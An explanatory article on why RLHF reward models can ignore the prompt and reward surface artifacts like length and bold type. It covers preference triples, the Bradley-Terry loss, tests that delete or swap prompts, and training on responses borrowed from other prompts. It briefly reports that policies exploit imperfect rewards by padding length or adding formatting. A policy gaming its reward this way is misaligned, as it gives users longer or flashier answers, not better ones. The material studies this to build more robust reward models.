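# Training reward models with responses taken from other prompts

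## How a reward model can learn to ignore the prompt

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number that rates the response. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that produces the number. Chatbot developers train one on human judgments of which of two responses is better, then use its scores to train a second language model, the policy, to write responses that score well. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

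The procedure works only as far as the score tracks what people wanted. A reward model can learn what preferred responses tend to look like (long, say, or full of bold type) and give little weight to what the prompt asked. This is still a problem. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) names response length and an overly agreeable tone as cues that reward models often overfit to. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proposed a remedy that needs no new human labels. It adds responses written for other prompts to the training data as competitors, so that a polished response can lose for being off-topic. The paper calls the resulting model a robust reward model, or RRM.

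### Preference triples and the Bradley-Terry loss

Human preference data comes in preference triples. Each triple holds a prompt, a chosen response, which the judge preferred, and a rejected response. Here are three invented ones on unrelated subjects:

| Triple | Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk? | **Ten minutes**, counted from when the water boils. Then cool the egg in cold water. | Three minutes. |
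| Capital | What is the capital of Australia? | **Canberra.** The federal parliament has sat there since 1927. | It is Canberra. |
| Apology | Write a short apology for missing a meeting. | **Sorry I missed this morning's meeting.** I will read the notes and send comments by noon. | Sorry, I forgot. |

A judge could defend each choice by pointing to the prompt. Three minutes leaves the yolk runny, the curt apology would not mend much, and the rejected response about Canberra is correct but less detailed. But each chosen response also opens in bold type and is longer than the rejected one, and neither feature has anything to do with what the prompt asked. A prompt-independent artifact is a feature like these that affects the reward whatever the prompt is.

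The usual way to turn such triples into a scoring function is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes as the default for pairwise preference data in RLHF. The model gives each response its own score r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the response. The score difference, or reward gap, then fixes the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response y⁺ to the rejected response y⁻:

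P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the model to make the observed choices probable, which means lowering the average of this loss over all triples:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

When the reward gap between the two responses is 0, the chosen response has a probability of one half and the loss is 0.693. A gap of 2 in favour of the chosen response gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.127, while a gap of 2 in favour of the rejected response gives a loss of 2.127. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences. Each difference is between two responses to the same prompt, so adding five points to the reward of every response to the egg prompt does not change the loss.

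The main alternative is a pairwise ranking model, which reads the prompt and both responses together and outputs "A" or "B". The probability it gives to "A" is the preference probability. Liu and colleagues used this type in their experiments and shuffled the order of the two responses so that position carried no information. A pairwise model is more flexible because it does not have to express every comparison as a difference between two separate scores.

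Two uses of a reward model recur in experiments on this subject. In best-of-N, the policy writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model selects the one with the highest score, which does not change the policy's weights. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the policy directly on preference triples. Its loss has the Bradley-Terry form, with r(x, y) replaced by β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], where π is the probability the policy gives to the response, π₀ is the probability under a frozen reference model, and β is a constant. DPO does not require a reward model, but researchers often use one to create the triples by scoring several sampled responses and taking the best as chosen and the worst as rejected.

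### Why the loss can fall without the prompt

Both responses in a triple answer the same prompt. So the prompt cannot separate them by itself; it helps only in combination with what each response contains. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, make this explicit by splitting the reward into two parts. One part, call it b(y), depends on the response alone. The other, c(x, y), depends on prompt and response together. The reward gap then splits as well:

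r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = [ b(y⁺) − b(y⁻) ] + [ c(x, y⁺) − c(x, y⁻) ]

The first bracket is the prompt-free reward gap, the part that stays the same when the prompt changes. The loss depends only on the sum of the two brackets, so training can lower the loss equally well by increasing either one.

The data could still force the issue. If the same two responses turned up under two prompts with opposite labels, no b(y) could satisfy both, and the model would have to consult the prompt. Ordinary preference data almost never contains such a case. As Mao and colleagues point out, the space of possible responses is vastly larger than any dataset, so different triples typically contain different response pairs. A flexible enough function of the responses alone could in principle fit every label. (They also found reward gaps in a strong public reward model staying near their original values under substituted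 prompts.)

In the running example, even a simple function can fit the data without using the prompt. A model that gives 2 points to every response with bold type and 0 to every other response has a gap of 2 on all three triples and an average loss of 0.127. The loss is low even though the model has learned nothing about eggs or apologies. If the Australian question is placed above the two egg responses, the gap is still 2, so the model still rates ten minutes of boiling well above three minutes, even though the question asks about a capital city.

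Liu and colleagues give a numerical example of this. Suppose 80% of the chosen responses in a dataset are longer than the rejected ones. A reward model can then reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. A pairwise ranking model that gives the longer response a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.500, compared with 0.693 for one that assigns 0.5 to each response, and it achieves this without using the content of the prompt or the responses. This is the lowest loss it can reach from length alone. To lower it further, the model needs something that identifies the other 20%, which might be the prompt but might equally be a second artifact.

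Mao and colleagues built a dataset with this 80/20 slant from a public preference collection and trained a small Llama model on it. The prompt-related part of the gap grew gradually. The prompt-free part grew much faster on triples where the chosen response was longer and fell on triples where it was shorter, as expected if the model was mostly learning length. The slant in ordinary data is milder. In the collection of about 700,000 pairs that Liu and colleagues used, around 60% of chosen responses were longer, and at 60% a pure length rule only reduces the loss to 0.673. These figures suggest that length alone is a weak shortcut, so the concern depends on many artifacts adding up, including ones nobody has thought to measure.

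Liu and colleagues also give a formal argument, in which the preference label may depend on two signals. The contextual signal is how well each response serves the prompt, and the artifact signal depends only on the responses. They prove that ordinary training sometimes cannot establish that the artifact has no influence on the label. The proof uses the extreme case in which the two signals are perfectly correlated. One can then move weight from the contextual signal to the artifact without changing any predicted probability, so more data of the same kind would not help. In the 80/20 dataset the correlation is imperfect, and the exceptions provide evidence about which signal matters. The proof therefore shows that preference data can be insufficient to rule out the artifact's influence, but it doesn't show that this is usually the case.

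A reward model starts as a language model that can already read a prompt, and doing so would improve its predictions. Ordinary training allows it to ignore the prompt but doesn't force it to, and a real reward model presumably uses the prompt to some extent and ignores it to some extent. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) states the problem with about the right strength: standard objectives do not explicitly require the model to separate the causes of quality from features that merely accompany it.

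### What optimization does to a small bias

A reward model that is right 80% of the time on human preference data can still be unreliable when used with a policy, because the responses it then compares differ from those in the data. In Best-of-N sampling with N = 64, the token counter always returns the longest of the 64 responses, even if it is padded. Length correlated with quality in the training pairs because people who write a fuller answer often have more to say, but this correlation need not hold once length becomes the target. In DPO, the token counter would label the longest sample as chosen and the shortest as rejected, and the policy would train on those labels.

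This is an example of a general problem called reward overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimizing heavily against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower quality as measured by a stronger one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this happens in both reinforcement learning and Best-of-N sampling. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds that the reward model's errors get worse as training proceeds, because the policy's responses change while the reward model stays fixed. The paper lists length, markdown formatting and emojis among the patterns that policies exploit.

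The effect can be very large for length. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) compared responses of similar length before and after reinforcement learning to measure how much of the rise in reward did not come from longer responses. On WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, only 2% of the gain remained. Training on a reward for length alone gave results comparable to training on the real reward model. More of the gain remained on a dataset of Stack Exchange questions, but probably because responses there were already close to the length limit.

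Many methods penalize length directly, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that correcting for one feature can shift optimization pressure onto others that correlate with it. A remedy that doesn't require a list of artifacts is therefore attractive, at least in theory.

### Pairing responses with the wrong prompt

Ordinary data doesn't constrain b(y) because each pair of responses appears only with its own prompt. Moving responses between prompts addresses this by creating two new kinds of training pair. A response is matched to the prompt it was written for and mismatched to any other.

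In a non-contextual pair, the response that matches the prompt is labeled better than one taken from another prompt. For example, the Australian question's chosen response ("Canberra. The federal parliament has sat there since 1927.") is labeled better than the chosen response from the egg triple. Both responses open in bold, so the bold-type rule produces a gap of 0 and does no better than chance. The egg response has fifteen words and the Canberra response has nine, so a rule that prefers longer responses picks the wrong one.

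The training data can also include the same two responses under the egg prompt, where the egg response wins. A model that scores the responses without using the prompt assigns the same reward gap between them in both pairs. Any nonzero gap lowers the loss on one pair and raises it on the other, and the lowest average loss such a model can reach is 0.693, with a gap of 0. To get a lower loss, the model has to use the prompt, but it only needs to recognize the prompt's subject.

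A neutral pair consists of two mismatched responses, and its label is a tie. One example is the two egg responses, "Ten minutes, counted from when the water boils..." and "Three minutes.", placed under the request for an apology. Neither works as an apology, so whatever made the first one better no longer applies, and the remaining differences are mostly length and bold type. If a tie means a target probability of one half, the bold-type rule, with its gap of 2, incurs a loss of 1.127. A gap of 0 would reduce the loss to 0.693, the minimum for a tie, so training on the pair pushes the prompt-free reward gap directly toward zero.

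The idea goes back to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) supports another (the hypothesis). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) labelled about 67% of a standard test set correctly with a classifier that never saw the premise. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) found a similar problem in six of ten datasets, and *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) trained models with premises swapped in from other examples. In 2023, work on reward consistency extended the question to reward models. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, published 2024) took pairs of similar prompts, such as what RAM and ROM stand for, and checked whether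 a reward model could tell which answer belonged to which. Liu and colleagues posted the RRM paper, which added mismatched responses to the reward model's training data, on 20 September 2024.

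## Testing whether a reward model uses the prompt

Researchers have used four tests to measure how much a given reward model ignores the prompt. The egg question shows how they work.

The simplest test is to delete the prompt. The tester scores "Ten minutes, counted from when the water boils..." and "Three minutes." on their own and checks how much the scores change. A second test puts both responses under an unrelated prompt, such as the question about Australia, and compares the reward gap with the original one. The tester can also swap in a similar prompt with a different right answer, such as how long to boil an egg for a runny yolk. "Three minutes." should now score higher, so a model that scores the responses alone must get one of the two egg questions wrong. A final test, which doesn't use the reward model, is to train a classifier to predict the judge's choice from the two responses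 without the prompt. This measures how many of the labels any model could predict without it.

| Test | Result if the model ignores the prompt | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the prompt | All scores stay the same | A response often gives away its own prompt |
| Unrelated prompt, same two responses | The reward gap stays the same | Neither response is any use, so the right gap is debatable |
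| Similar prompt, same two responses | Half of the comparisons come out right | Suitable prompts take work to find or write |
| Classifier on responses alone | Does not apply, because the test is of the data | Some of what the classifier learns is real quality |

Only the similar-prompt test has a clear right answer. No judge compared the egg responses without a question. Under the question about Australia, both responses are irrelevant, so a tie or a slight preference for the better-written one would be defensible.

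### Deleting the question from mathematics problems

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies the deletion test to reward models for mathematics. These models learn from solutions labelled correct or incorrect, rather than from preferences between two responses, and they output the probability that a solution is correct. An outcome reward model gives one probability for the whole solution, while a process reward model gives one after each step, and the paper uses the one after the last step. The tests covered two Skywork process models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two models built on Llama 3.1 8B, one outcome model and one process model.

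The main experiment used best-of-N. A language model wrote N solutions to each problem, the reward model selected one, and the researchers averaged the accuracy of the selected solutions over four benchmarks. They then repeated the selection with the question removed, and again with the questions shuffled so that solutions were paired with the wrong ones. The last two columns below give the share of the best-of-N gain that remains after each change. Without a reward model, the language model's accuracy is 64.4. For the 1.5B model, selection adds 2.1 points with the question and 1.7 without it, so 81% of the gain remains.

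| Reward model | N | No reward model | With question | Question deleted | Question shuffled | Gain surviving deletion | Gain surviving shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, process | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 81% | 48% |
| Skywork 7B, process | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 93% | 10% |
| Llama 8B, outcome | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 71% | −8% |
| Llama 8B, process | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 77% | −20% |

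The Skywork percentages are rough because the model writing the solutions was already strong, so selection added little. For the 1.5B model, the share of this gain that remained after deleting the question was 50% at N = 4 and 89% at N = 8. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, deleting the question at N = 8 raised accuracy from 84.6% to 86.4%, but that is a difference of nine problems and more likely noise than a benefit of hiding the question. The Llama figures are more reliable because the solutions came from a weak 1B model and good selection added eight to ten points. Most of that gain remained after deleting the question, but none remained after shuffling.

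Xu and colleagues also measured how much individual scores changed, using the 1.5B Skywork model and 32 solutions per question. Deleting the question changed scores the least. Shuffling changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed them the most, especially on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Cutting the solution reduced accuracy more than cutting the question did. Removing the last half of the solution's steps lowered best-of-16 accuracy for the 1.5B model to 64.6, almost the level without a reward model.

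They conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is internally consistent, and that researchers have overstated the role of understanding the problem. The first claim is plausible. But shuffling the question or changing its numbers hurt performance more than any other change to it, and neither would have had any effect if the models ignored the question. The reward models evidently compare the solution with the question when one is given, though they still perform fairly well without it.

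### Why deletion is weak evidence

If a reward model can manage without the question, that is weaker evidence against it than it sounds, because a worked solution usually restates the question. For example, a solution might read, "There are 4 boxes with 12 eggs each, so 48 eggs. Nine broke, which leaves 39." Anyone can reconstruct the problem from this and check the arithmetic. The question would help only if the solution had misread it, for instance if the boxes actually held 14 eggs. Deleting the question therefore still leaves a somewhat less reliable copy of its information in the solution.

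The question is even less useful for selection in best-of-N because all N solutions come from a model that was given the question, so nearly all of them address the right problem. They differ in errors of arithmetic and logic, which a reader can often spot from the solution alone. A careful human marker would probably also keep most of their accuracy on this task without seeing the question.

Another drawback of deletion is that an empty prompt is unlike anything in the model's training data, so a large change in the scores could be due more to the unfamiliar input than to the missing question. Neither a small nor a large change is very informative by itself, and the result is most useful when compared with a shuffled condition, as in the table above.

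### Unrelated prompts and the reward gap

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model with strong benchmark results, on two preference datasets from its own training data. For each pair of responses, they computed the reward gap under the original prompt and then under prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps under random prompts stayed centred on the original values.

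The evidence is limited to a graph of means and standard deviations for one reward model, with no single figure for how much of the gap remained. The model had also trained on these pairs, so it may have memorized which response was preferred in some of them. That would make the gaps look more stable than they would be on new responses.

Still, it seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, whose reward models lost most of their value under a wrong question. Much of the disagreement arises because the two papers measure different things. Suppose a reward model gives the two egg responses 5 and 3 under the egg question, and −4 and −6 under the question about Australia. Swapping the question lowers each score by nine points but leaves the gap between them at 2. The swap therefore has a large effect on the individual scores, whose change is measured in the first of Xu and colleagues' analyses, but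 no effect on the gap.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that tests based on reward gaps detect a mismatch only if it affects one response more than the other. Part of c(x, y), defined in the previous section, can be a penalty for being off-topic. Two responses to the same prompt are usually equally off-topic under a random prompt, so the penalty is the same for both and cancels in the difference.

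Cancellation cannot explain everything, though. A penalty shared by all N solutions would leave the highest-scoring one in first place, and shuffling the questions did change which solutions Xu and colleagues' models selected. Several explanations are possible:

- Competing solutions to a mathematics problem often differ in a number that the question fixes, so a wrong question can reverse their order, while two chat responses may differ mostly in fullness and polish.
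- The mathematics models output probabilities. Under a wrong question these may all crowd near zero, leaving the order to small accidents.
- Mao and colleagues' result is about where the gaps centre, and individual gaps can scatter widely around that centre.
- Xu and colleagues' description leaves open whether all N solutions to a problem stood under the same wrong question. If they did not, each had its own penalty and the ranking would break down for that reason alone.

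Neither paper separates these.

### Newer reward models under the wrong prompt

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also provide the best recent evidence on whether reward models detect a mismatch between prompt and response. They used 519 prompts from the validation part of HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses with human helpfulness ratings, and scored each response under its own prompt and four random others. A model that ignored the prompt would rank the right one first 20% of the time by chance. Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters ranked it first for 88% to 99% of responses. Moving a response to a random prompt lowered its score by 1.09 to 3.65 standard deviations, depending on the model.

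To check whether the original prompts get high scores regardless of the response, the researchers replaced every response with the same polite sentence, which thanks the user and promises to help. The original prompt then ranked first 19% to 21% of the time, so the effect depends on the actual response.

They also compared each prompt with three related prompts that a language model wrote to ask for something else. The drop was smaller for all six models but still between 1.08 and 2.55 standard deviations, so the models respond to more than a change of subject.

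Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained their own reward model by fine-tuning a 1.7B language model on 6,667 ordinary preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. No pair contained a mismatched response, and the loss doesn't reward detecting one. Perhaps more surprisingly, the model's scores still fell by about 2.0 standard deviations when responses were paired with random prompts. The ability to detect mismatches presumably comes from the underlying language model, which learned from ordinary text that answers follow their questions.

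These results rule out the possibility that a reward model ignores the prompt entirely and scores only the response. They don't rule out the problem that Mao and colleagues measured. A model can give every off-topic response a low score and still add the same two points for bold type under every prompt. Best-of-N and DPO depend on score differences like this between responses that are all on topic.

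The test also requires careful formatting. For four of the five models whose input normally includes an end-of-text marker, leaving out the marker reduced the drop under random prompts by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations. Without the marker, a good reward model could look as if it hardly used the prompt.

### Measuring the prompt-free reward gap

If the reward gap between two responses were 2 under every prompt, the prompt-free gap would be 2. Real gaps vary from prompt to prompt, so separating out the prompt-free part requires a rule. In a conference presentation of their work, Mao and colleagues describe the prompt-free part with a question: "If the prompt is unknown, which response does the reward model prefer?" The prompt-related part is the difference between the gap under the actual prompt and the prompt-free gap.

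Their definition works like a handicap in sport. Take all the prompts that the two responses might plausibly have answered, and find the number d that, subtracted from the gap under every one of them, leaves the responses evenly matched overall:

average over plausible prompts x of σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − d ) = 1/2

Here σ is the function from the previous section that turns a gap into a probability. The average falls steadily as d grows, from almost 1 when d is very negative to almost 0 when d is very large. It therefore equals one half at exactly one value of d, which a binary search can find.

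Suppose there are three equally plausible prompts, and the gaps under them are 2.0, 1.5 and −0.5. If rewards lie between −3 and 3, every gap lies between −6 and 6, so the search for d starts with that range. At the midpoint, 0, the average probability is 0.69, which is above one half, so d must be greater than 0. At the next midpoint, 3, the average is 0.16, which is too low, so d must lie between 0 and 3. The average is still too low at 1.5, where it is 0.41, and too high at 0.75, where it is 0.56. Further steps give d ≈ 1.06, where the three probabilities are about 0.72, 0.61 and 0.17. Subtracting d from the gaps leaves their prompt-related parts, which are 0.94, 0.44 and −1.56.

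In this example d is close to the plain average of the gaps, which is 1.0. The search is still useful because a few extreme rewards can dominate a plain average. Mao and colleagues give the example of a response that scores a million points more than its rival under one prompt in a thousand, and one point less under all the others. Its average lead is about 999 points, although it loses under almost every prompt. With their definition d is about −1, which favours the response that usually wins, because σ caps how much any single prompt can contribute.

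Mao and colleagues derive the definition from two requirements in information theory. The prompt-free part should carry no information that depends on the prompt, and the prompt-related part should carry none about which response the model favours when the prompt is unknown. Among the splits that meet both requirements, they look for the one with the most informative prompt-related part, and they prove that a split with the one-half property achieves this. The derivation assumes that the two parts add up to the reward, which they admit may not suit every reward model. They do not use the prompt-related part as a score on its own.

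### Which prompts count as plausible

Choosing the prompts is the hard part. Strictly, a prompt's weight should be proportional to how common it is, times the probability that it would produce the first response, times the probability that it would produce the second. If the responses come from a language model that the researcher can run, the researcher can calculate the probability of a response given a prompt by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each successive token.

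For responses of ordinary length, this concentrates the weight on very few prompts. Suppose each token of a 100-token response is 10% less probable under another prompt than under the original. The whole response is then about 38,000 times less probable, and for a pair of such responses the ratio is over a billion. Unless the sample contains a near-copy of the original prompt, the original gets practically all the weight, and d equals the original gap. The calculation then labels the whole gap prompt-free, even for a model that follows the prompt perfectly.

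For datasets where the generation probabilities are unknown, Mao and colleagues use a shortcut. They sample prompts from the dataset, give the original prompt a fixed weight p, and divide the rest equally among the others. This avoids the collapse but makes the result depend on p. In the example above, if the gap under the original prompt is 2.0, the same reward model gets d ≈ 1.06 with equal weights, 1.76 with p = 0.8, and 2.0 with p = 1. Mao and colleagues describe the p = 1 case as a pessimistic estimate, since a preference seen under only one prompt might be spurious.

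Random prompts also have the problem that the responses are rarely plausible answers to them. Neither egg response answers a question about Australia, so the gap on that prompt measures how the model compares two irrelevant texts. Prompts that both responses could plausibly answer, such as questions about runny yolks, quail eggs or cooking at altitude, would be more informative, but a preference dataset is unlikely to contain many of them. Because d depends on the chosen prompts as well as the reward model, it is safest to compare values of d only when they were computed on the same set of prompts.

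### Two datasets built to check the measure

Mao and colleagues tested whether d detects a planted bias by training a 1B Llama model on altered versions of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which draws on Reddit posts. One version, the 80/20 dataset from the previous section, keeps every pair whose chosen response is longer and adds a quarter as many whose chosen response is shorter. During training, d moved in opposite directions for the two groups, so it detects a strong length bias without any information about length. The trained model averaged 50.6% on RewardBench, a benchmark of two-way comparisons on which guessing gives 50%. The paper's proposed method, which postpones training on pairs with a large d, raised the average to 55.8%.

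The other version includes the same response pairs under two prompts with opposite labels, which ordinary data lacks. For half of the dataset, the researchers copied each triple, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the copy, and added a sentence to its prompt to justify the swap. If the originally chosen response was longer, they added "Give a response that is as short as possible." Otherwise, they asked for a response as long as possible.

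Adding the altered triples to the original training data lowered the model's average on RewardBench from 52.0% to 46.4% and its score on the reasoning questions from 49.0% to 36.5%, although one might expect such data to stop the model from ignoring the prompt. According to Mao and colleagues, the prompt-free part of the reward came to dominate the gap between responses and favoured the originally rejected ones. They attribute this to the altered triples being much easier to learn than the real preferences, because length alone decides which response is preferred.

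The poor benchmark results are evidence of harm, but the values of d are harder to interpret because the prompts sampled to calculate them presumably included many with the added sentence. A model could correctly score the originally chosen, longer response 1 point higher under ordinary prompts and the shorter one 3 points higher under prompts that ask for brevity. If half the sampled prompts are of each type, d is −1, which looks like a preference for the originally rejected response regardless of the prompt, even though the model follows the prompt in every case. The experiment does show that opposite labels for the same responses are not enough by themselves. If a single stock phrase explains the reversal, the model can learn the phrase and get worse at everything else.

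### Similar prompts with different answers

The similar-prompt test is older than the work on mismatched training pairs. To build the Contrast Instructions benchmark, Shen and colleagues searched four datasets (technical questions, translation, summarization and paraphrase) for pairs of similar prompts with different preferred responses. They measured similarity with a sentence-embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. They kept pairs with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, so that the prompts were easy to confuse but differed in meaning. In one pair, the first prompt asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the second asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue).

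They computed two scores. Response consistency is how often the model scores the right response to a prompt above the similar prompt's response. Instruction consistency is how often it scores a response higher under its own prompt than under the similar one. Reward models based on LLaMA-7B, each trained on one of the four datasets, averaged 53.6% on response consistency and 49.4% on instruction consistency, where guessing gives 50%. Three of the researchers, voting on 100 examples, reached 82.8% and 81.7%.

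The 53.6% is stronger evidence than the low instruction consistency. Instruction consistency compares one response under two prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss leaves a constant free for each prompt, and these constants can reverse that comparison. The low score might therefore reflect only arbitrary constants, and Shen and colleagues expected it to be lower because training never ranks prompts. The 53.6% comes from comparing the right response with the wrong one under the same prompt, as in training, so the constants cannot explain why the models could barely tell them apart.

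There is also a simple quantity that avoids the constants. With prompts A and B and their responses a and b, subtract the gap under B from the gap under A:

[ r(A, a) − r(A, b) ] − [ r(B, a) − r(B, b) ]

A constant added to every score for a prompt cancels within each bracket, and any part of the score that depends only on the response cancels between the brackets, so the result is exactly zero for a model that ignores the prompt. If the cyan answer scores 4.0 and the red answer 3.0 under the subtractive question, and 3.5 and 3.2 under the additive one, the result is 0.7. The prompt has some influence, but too little to stop the model from scoring the cyan answer higher under both questions. Counting correct answers would give one out of two, the same as for a model that ignores the prompt.

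Shen and colleagues' models date from 2023 and are now mostly of historical interest. The related prompts in *Poolwise* are a rough modern counterpart to instruction consistency, though probably easier, and all six newer models clearly lowered their scores for those prompts. But current models still have trouble when prompts on the same subject call for different styles of answer. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with a benchmark of 1,097 cases. Each case starts with one task and four responses that differ in style, such as in formality, length or technicality. A language model then writes four prompts, each making a different response the best choice. In one case about the meaning of armed robbery, a request for a precise legal definition calls for the terse, formal response, and a request for a safety workshop for teenagers calls for the long, casual one.

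The same four responses appear under all four prompts, so a reward model that ignores the prompt ranks them the same way every time. For any two responses, it is right under one of their prompts and wrong under the other, so it scores 50% on pairs. Its top-ranked response is the best choice under one prompt in four, so it scores 25% at picking the best of the four. Among 24 reward models, the highest scores were 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% at picking the best of the four. The best models therefore do use this type of prompt information, but they still pick the wrong response from the four about half the time. These results partly agree with the random-prompt test, as Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM, which reacted least to a wrong prompt in *Poolwise*, scored 62.68% on pairs, while three of the other models in that test scored between 64.66% and 69.97%. Language models trained with DPO can also act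 as reward models, through the ratio of probabilities in the DPO loss. The Tulu 3 model of this type scored only 55.38%.

A reward model's score can also change with the prompt when it shouldn't. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test that changes only a demographic word in the prompt, for example from "black" to "white", and keeps the response identical. The experiment used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the model with the highest score on pairs in RMGAP. Responses written for the "white" version of a prompt scored 0.331 points higher under that version than under the "black" one. Responses written for the "black" version also scored higher under the "white" one, by 0.153 points.

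If responses to both versions of the prompt get the same bonus when scored with their own version, these figures split into a shift of about 0.24 in favour of "white" prompts and an own-prompt bonus of about 0.09. The shift cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, but the bonus does not, so training on such rewards would encourage a policy to tailor its answers to the demographic word. By the usual measures this counts as using the prompt, which is a good reason to prefer tests that specify how the reward should change.

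### Predicting preferences from the responses alone

The final test measures how well a model could do while ignoring the prompt. It applies to preference data a method from natural language inference, in which classifiers make predictions without the premise. The simplest version is the length rule, which would be right for about 60% of Liu and colleagues' pairs.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a stronger baseline. In this benchmark, the better response is the one that meets a particular user's requirements. To test whether style alone could identify that response, the paper trained simple classifiers on stylistic features of the responses in 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. None exceeded 65% accuracy. In a second check, paraphrasing changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 percentage points.

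An accuracy of up to 65% is well short of solving the benchmark, but it isn't negligible. It is also only a lower limit on the accuracy possible from the responses alone, since a full language model could find cues that a simple classifier restricted to style misses. A better test would be to train the same reward model twice on the same pairs, once with the prompts and once with every prompt left blank, and compare the accuracies on new prompts. If the two versions reached 75% and 72%, the prompt would be adding three points, and training on such data would do little to make a reward model rely on it.

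A related method is to predict the reward model's scores from the response alone. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried four types of predictor, using embeddings of the response and simple features of its text. They put all responses to a prompt in either the training data or the test data, so that a predictor could not use the subject of a test response to recognize a prompt from training. The predictors explained between 7% and 35% of the variance in the rewards. The unexplained variance doesn't necessarily come from the prompt, because the predictors were far simpler than the reward models and may have missed other ways the rewards depend on the response.

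High accuracy from the responses alone would not prove that the data is bad, because some features of a good response are good under almost any prompt. For example, a classifier can correctly give a low score to "the capital of Australia is Sydney" without seeing the question, because the claim is false.

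## Building and labelling the pairs

A reward model that does badly on these tests needs training pairs that it can't rank correctly from the responses alone. Liu and colleagues make such pairs by shuffling existing preference data.

### Fifteen pairs from three triples

The recipe has five steps:

1. Make two shuffled copies of the dataset.
2. Place the dataset and the two copies side by side, so that each row holds three triples, which are almost always unrelated.
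3. Keep the prompt of the first triple in the row and all six responses, and discard the other two prompts.
4. Form every possible pair of the six responses, which gives 15.
5. Label each pair by how many of its responses match the prompt. If both do, the original judgment stands. If only one does, it wins. If neither does, the pair is a tie.

Two of the six responses match the prompt and four don't. One pair is therefore the original, 2 × 4 = 8 are non-contextual, and the remaining 6 are neutral. Suppose the egg triple comes first in a row with the other two triples from the running example. The 14 additions then all use the question about boiling an egg for a firm yolk:

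| Pair | Response | Competing response | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ten minutes, counted from... | Canberra. The federal... | Ten minutes wins |
| 2 | Ten minutes, counted from... | It is Canberra. | Ten minutes wins |
| 3 | Ten minutes, counted from... | Sorry I missed... | Ten minutes wins |
| 4 | Ten minutes, counted from... | Sorry, I forgot. | Ten minutes wins |
| 5 | Three minutes. | Canberra. The federal... | Three minutes wins |
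| 6 | Three minutes. | It is Canberra. | Three minutes wins |
| 7 | Three minutes. | Sorry I missed... | Three minutes wins |
| 8 | Three minutes. | Sorry, I forgot. | Three minutes wins |
| 9 | Canberra. The federal... | It is Canberra. | Tie |
| 10 | Sorry I missed... | Sorry, I forgot. | Tie |
| 11 | Canberra. The federal... | Sorry I missed... | Tie |
| 12 | Canberra. The federal... | Sorry, I forgot. | Tie |
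| 13 | It is Canberra. | Sorry I missed... | Tie |
| 14 | It is Canberra. | Sorry, I forgot. | Tie |

In pseudocode:

```
copy1 = shuffle(data)
copy2 = shuffle(data)
for first, second, third in zip(data, copy1, copy2):
    if second or third has the same prompt as first: skip this row
    matched    = [first.chosen, first.rejected]
    mismatched = [second.chosen, second.rejected,
                  third.chosen, third.rejected]
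    for m in matched:
        for u in mismatched:
            add(first.prompt, m, u, probability that m wins = 1)
    for each pair (u, v) from mismatched:
        add(first.prompt, u, v, probability that u wins = 0.5)
```

The line that skips rows with a repeated prompt is a precaution that Liu and colleagues' sample code does not include.

Using all three prompts in a row would give 45 combinations, but Liu and colleagues keep only the first prompt for simplicity. Every triple comes first in one row, so every prompt still gets its 14 additions. However, most non-contextual pairs lose their mirror image. For example, the egg response beats the Canberra response in pair 1, but the same two responses appear under the question about Australia only if the egg triple is also in the row that begins with the Australia triple, which almost never happens in a large dataset.

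Shuffling partly makes up for this. A shuffled copy contains every triple exactly once, so each response appears as a mismatched response in exactly two rows. It loses two non-contextual pairs in each of those rows and wins four in its own. Every response therefore wins as often as it loses, including long responses and those in bold type. Drawing partners independently at random would balance wins and losses only on average.

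### A bad answer against an irrelevant one

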